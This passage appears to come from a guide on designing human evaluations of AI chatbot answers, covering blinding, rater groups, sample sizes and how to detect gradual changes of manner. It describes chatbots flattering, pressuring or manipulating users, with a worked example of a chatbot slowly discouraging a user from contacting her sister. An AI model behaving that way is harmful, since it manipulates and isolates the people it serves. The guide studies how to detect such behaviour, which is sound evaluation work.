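The forensic precedent supports locking and ordering the judgements more than it supports rewriting the answers, because a forensic examiner starts with the actual evidence, while a rater who starts with a neutral rewrite sees an edited copy. This is a reason to use the lightest blinding that works, such as plain-text display, and to rewrite answers only when the organiser has evidence that tone is causing errors.

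### Staged unblinding in a business benchmark

Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, used staged unblinding for a different purpose. Their benchmark, BusinessCaseBench, has 615 questions drawn from business-school cases, and an AI judge grades each answer against an automatically generated checklist. To test whether people would agree with the checklists and the judge, the researchers hid both from the annotators. They did not change the style of the answers.

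Three annotators with experience grading business cases followed seven steps. They checked that the question and the reference solution were usable, then wrote their own checklist of at least three criteria. They saw the AI's answer only after writing the checklist, and then graded it. Next they assessed the automated checklist and the AI judge's grade, and finally they compared each with their own.

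The published agreement figures cover ten assignments that all three annotators graded. Human and automated scores had a rank correlation of 0.54 and were within ten percentage points of each other 40% of the time. Two human scores were that close only 46.7% of the time, so the AI judge agreed with the annotators nearly as often as they agreed with each other. On one answer, the human scores ranged from 0% to 100%.

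After seeing the automated grade, annotators preferred it or called it equivalent to their own in 74% of cases. It may have alerted them to something they had missed, or they may have deferred to it. The study can't distinguish these explanations, but because the annotators graded first, the automated grade could not have influenced their initial scores. The study doesn't show how much bias this two-stage design prevented, since no comparison group graded without it.

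Writing the criteria before seeing the answer is worth copying, because a rater then can't adjust the standard to suit an attractive answer. But the annotators' checklists differed by 3.6 items on average, and the same answer can score differently on different checklists. An organiser comparing systems should have the raters agree on one list for each prompt before the first stage begins.

### One group of raters or two

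The same people can do both stages, or a second group can take over when the originals appear. A second group can cost less if checking the facts requires specialists. Suppose a specialist takes six minutes to check the facts in an answer, and rating its manner takes two more minutes for someone who already knows the answer or three for someone who doesn't. One group then spends eight minutes per answer and two groups spend nine. But if specialists cost $3 a minute and ordinary raters cost $1, one group of specialists costs $24 per answer and the two groups cost $21. In a small exercise, recruiting and training the second group may cancel the saving.

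If the same raters do both stages, the main risk is that their first judgement influences their second. A rater who has confirmed every fact may forgive a pushy tone, and one who has found a mistake may judge the tone too harshly, much as Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers marked down the facts in irrelevant answers. Raters who have read the neutral version also already know what the answer says, so they may not feel its flattery or pressure as a user would on first reading.

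Carry-over helps raters judge certainty, because they need to know the facts to tell whether an answer is too certain. If a second group does the later stage, its raters should lock their other ratings first, then see the list of confirmed errors and rate whether the answer's certainty was justified.

Two groups also give more independent evidence. If one group finds an error and the other finds the tone manipulative, the organiser has two separate reasons for concern. When one person gives both low marks, the second may only reflect the first. The MOOVE study of clinicians shares this weakness. A single group is better for measuring how much the cues change a content grade, because comparing each rater's two grades largely cancels out that rater's harshness or leniency.

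Using separate raters for each stage is usually worth the money when the grades will decide whether to release a system. In other cases, an organiser can have one group do both stages and give a random share of the originals to fresh raters to check for carry-over. This check needs fewer answers if the organiser plants some with known faults of manner. If fresh raters catch 70% of the faults and returning raters catch 50%, about 90 planted answers per group give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Without planted answers, detecting a difference between flag rates of 8% and 4% takes about 550 answers per group.

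### When the two grades disagree

An answer that scores 5 for content and 1 for safety averages 3, the same as a mediocre but harmless answer. The organiser should therefore report the two grades separately and decide beforehand how to handle each kind of disagreement between them.

When an output gets a good blinded grade but a bad safety rating, its facts may be right but its delivery harmful, or the facts themselves may be dangerous. Accurate instructions for making a poison, for example, would score well on correctness. The safety rating should stand in both cases, but someone should still compare the original with the rewritten version, in case the rewriter softened something the first-stage raters should have seen.

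When the blinded grade is bad but the safety rating is good, the error may be harmless, such as a wrong founding date for a company. The safety rater may also have missed a dangerous error because the answer read well. An expert who sees the list of errors, but not the safety rating, should decide whether any of them could hurt someone. If so, the organiser corrects the safety rating and records that the way the answer was written may have misled the rater.

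Sometimes a rater feels uneasy about an answer that passes every criterion, much as some OpenAI testers did before the GPT-4o update. The rater should be able to record this without naming a fault. A useful note quotes the passage and describes what a user might feel or do after reading it. Another person then reads about 20 other conversations with the same system, without seeing the note. If that person independently reports something similar, the organiser can turn it into a criterion and ask raters to apply it to new answers, since a criterion written to describe one set will fit that set. If the second reader finds nothing, the organiser keeps the note in case later ones resemble it.

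The organiser should also decide, before any results arrive, who can hold a release because of such a flag. Once a system has good scores and a launch date, people are tempted to dismiss a vague worry. One workable rule is that any rater can demand a review, and a named safety lead who doesn't report to the product team can hold the release during the review. That person, or someone equally independent, must give written reasons for lifting the hold.

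Reviews and holds need to be separate because false flags are common. If raters wrongly flag only 1% of safe answers, a set of 300 safe answers has a 95% chance of getting at least one flag, so holding the release for every flag would stop nearly every release.

### How many answers to read

Suppose that a fraction p of a system's answers show an unsafe manner. The chance that a random sample of n independent answers includes at least one is:

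1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For the chance of including at least one unsafe answer to reach 95%, n must be at least ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p). With p at 2%, that is 148.3, so the organiser needs 149 answers. If a rater notices only half of the unsafe answers, the rate of detectable cases falls to 1%, and the organiser needs 299 answers for a 95% chance of the rater noticing at least one.

| Share of answers with unsafe manner | Answers needed if raters notice every case | Answers needed if raters notice half |
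|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 2% | 149 | 299 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

By the same calculation, if raters read 149 answers and flag none, the organiser can be 95% confident that the unsafe rate is no higher than about 2%, provided the raters miss no unsafe answers. If they miss half of them, the rate could be as high as about 4%. The organiser can estimate how many they miss by planting answers with known faults.

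The formula requires independent answers, and answers to the same prompt are not independent. In BusinessCaseBench, scores on questions from the same case had an intraclass correlation of 0.22, where 0 means no similarity and 1 means identical scores. If manner were equally correlated across five answers to each prompt, those five would carry as much information as about 2.7 independent answers, and the organiser would need roughly 280 answers instead of 149. Unsafe manner may be more or less correlated than business scores, so using one answer per prompt is simpler.

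Choosing the right prompts can save far more reading. Suppose the 2% of answers that are unsafe all come from the tenth of prompts in which users are upset, where 20% of answers are unsafe. A sample from those prompts alone needs only 14 answers for a 95% chance of including an unsafe one, or 29 for the same chance of catching one if raters notice half. The organiser still needs a general sample, because unsafe answers may occur on kinds of prompts that nobody thought to check.

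Finding one case doesn't measure how common the behaviour is. Estimating a rate of about 2% to within one percentage point takes around 750 independent answers, even if the raters make no mistakes.

### How many raters per answer

With a fixed budget, every extra rating of one answer means one fewer answer read. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) simulated this trade-off using several sets of human ratings, including 350 chatbot conversations rated for safety. They compared two imaginary models against simulated human raters. The better model drew its judgements from the same spread of opinion as the people did, and the worse one from a distorted version. They then looked for the smallest budget that would detect the difference between the two models at the usual level of statistical significance.

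The best split depended on what they measured. The table shows the smallest budget they tested that succeeded, and the number of raters per item that gave the strongest result at that budget.

| Ratings that the simulation imitated | Matching the majority verdict | Matching the full spread of opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 ratings, 1 per item | 1,000 ratings, 120 per item |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 1,000 ratings, 1 per item | 500 ratings, 80 per item |
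| Offensiveness, with raters from 21 countries | 2,500 ratings, 2 per item | 1,000 ratings, 140 per item |
| Tweets about jobs, first question | 250 ratings, 1 per item | 250 ratings, 40 per item |
| Tweets about jobs, third question | 500 ratings, 100 per item | 250 ratings, 240 per item |

Korn and Welty (2026), two of the Google researchers behind the simulation, write in their summary, *Building better AI benchmarks*, that the usual one, three or five raters per item are often too few and that reliable results often need more than ten. This advice applies when organisers want to know how raters' opinions divide. For the majority verdict, one or two raters per item worked best in four of the five cases.

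People often disagree about a reply's manner. Suppose 30% of people would find a particular reply manipulative. If three raters read it, there is a 34% chance that none objects and a 78% chance that the majority verdict is "fine". With ten raters, the chance that nobody objects falls below 3%. Recording only the majority verdict would still hide the problem, so the organiser needs to keep the individual ratings.

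At 80 ratings per conversation, 500 ratings cover only six conversations. Six may be enough to tell two simulated models apart when the worse one is distorted on every item, but they are almost useless for finding a fault that appears in 2% of answers. Reading more answers is a better way to find such a fault than adding raters to each answer. If each rater independently notices the fault half the time it appears, one rater per answer needs 299 ratings for a 95% chance of detecting it at least once. Two raters per answer need 199 answers, or 398 ratings.

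Other research also suggests that the best number of ratings per item depends on the goal. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that, on a fixed budget, collecting as many as 100 responses per item could make a comparison more reproducible. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating each document once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. The second study had only three ratings per item, so it couldn't test the effect of collecting ten or more.

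The budgets in the table are probably too low for a real exercise. Pandita and colleagues did not test their results on newly collected ratings, and their simulation treats every rating as independent, but one person usually grades many answers and brings the same habits to all of them. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) includes those habits in its model and finds that significant results then require a larger budget, though it still recommends more responses per item.

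An organiser with 1,000 ratings for the second stage could split them evenly between two passes. In the first pass, 500 answers each get one trained rater. Ten new raters then read each of 50 answers, made up of the flagged ones and a random selection of the rest. If 2% of answers are unsafe and the first-pass raters notice half of them, the first pass has a 99% chance of finding at least one. The second pass shows how raters divide on the flagged answers, and the random selection gives some idea of what the first pass missed.

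### Long conversations

A chatbot's manner can change so gradually over a long conversation that no single reply stands out. Suppose a user mentions a quarrel with a sister. At turn 2 the chatbot suggests an evening apart to calm down, at turn 15 it remarks that the sister doesn't seem to listen, and at turn 40 it says there is no need to ring her. If its intimacy score rises by a tenth of a point per turn on a seven-point scale, the score can go from 2 to 6 in 40 turns. A rater who sees each turn separately has nothing to compare it with, and an average over the whole conversation would be about 4, which doesn't show the rise.

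Reading the turns in order helps, but a rater may get used to the growing intimacy as the user did. The organiser should also show raters an early and a late reply side by side, in random order and without the turns between, and ask which is more intimate or more flattering. If the manner hasn't changed, raters will pick the late reply about half the time.

A late reply may also be warmer because the user has raised something more painful. To check this, the organiser can send the user's late message to the same chatbot in a new conversation, adding only the facts needed to understand it. If the new reply is much more reserved, the long conversation itself has probably changed the chatbot's manner. It is better to compare several replies from each condition, since the chatbot may answer differently each time.

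First-stage raters can still check facts turn by turn, provided they can see what each reply refers to. Raters judge manner over the whole conversation, so the 149 independent answers in the earlier calculation become 149 conversations. Taking 149 turns from a few long chats would not be enough, because turns from the same chat are not independent.

### What to hide for each goal

| Goal | Cues to hide | Cues to keep | Check to run |
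|---|---|---|---|
| Find out whether answers are correct | Source, decorative formatting, friendliness | Hedges, conditions, warnings, layout that carries meaning | Compare the claims in both versions; include answers with known errors |
| Find out what people like | Source, other people's votes | Everything else | Report the ranking with and without regression adjustment |
| Find unsafe answers | Source, other people's grades | The full original and the conversation around it | Plant answers with known unsafe manner |
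| Detect a gradual change of manner | Source, which reply came first | Original wording of early and late replies | Compare the late reply with one from a new conversation |
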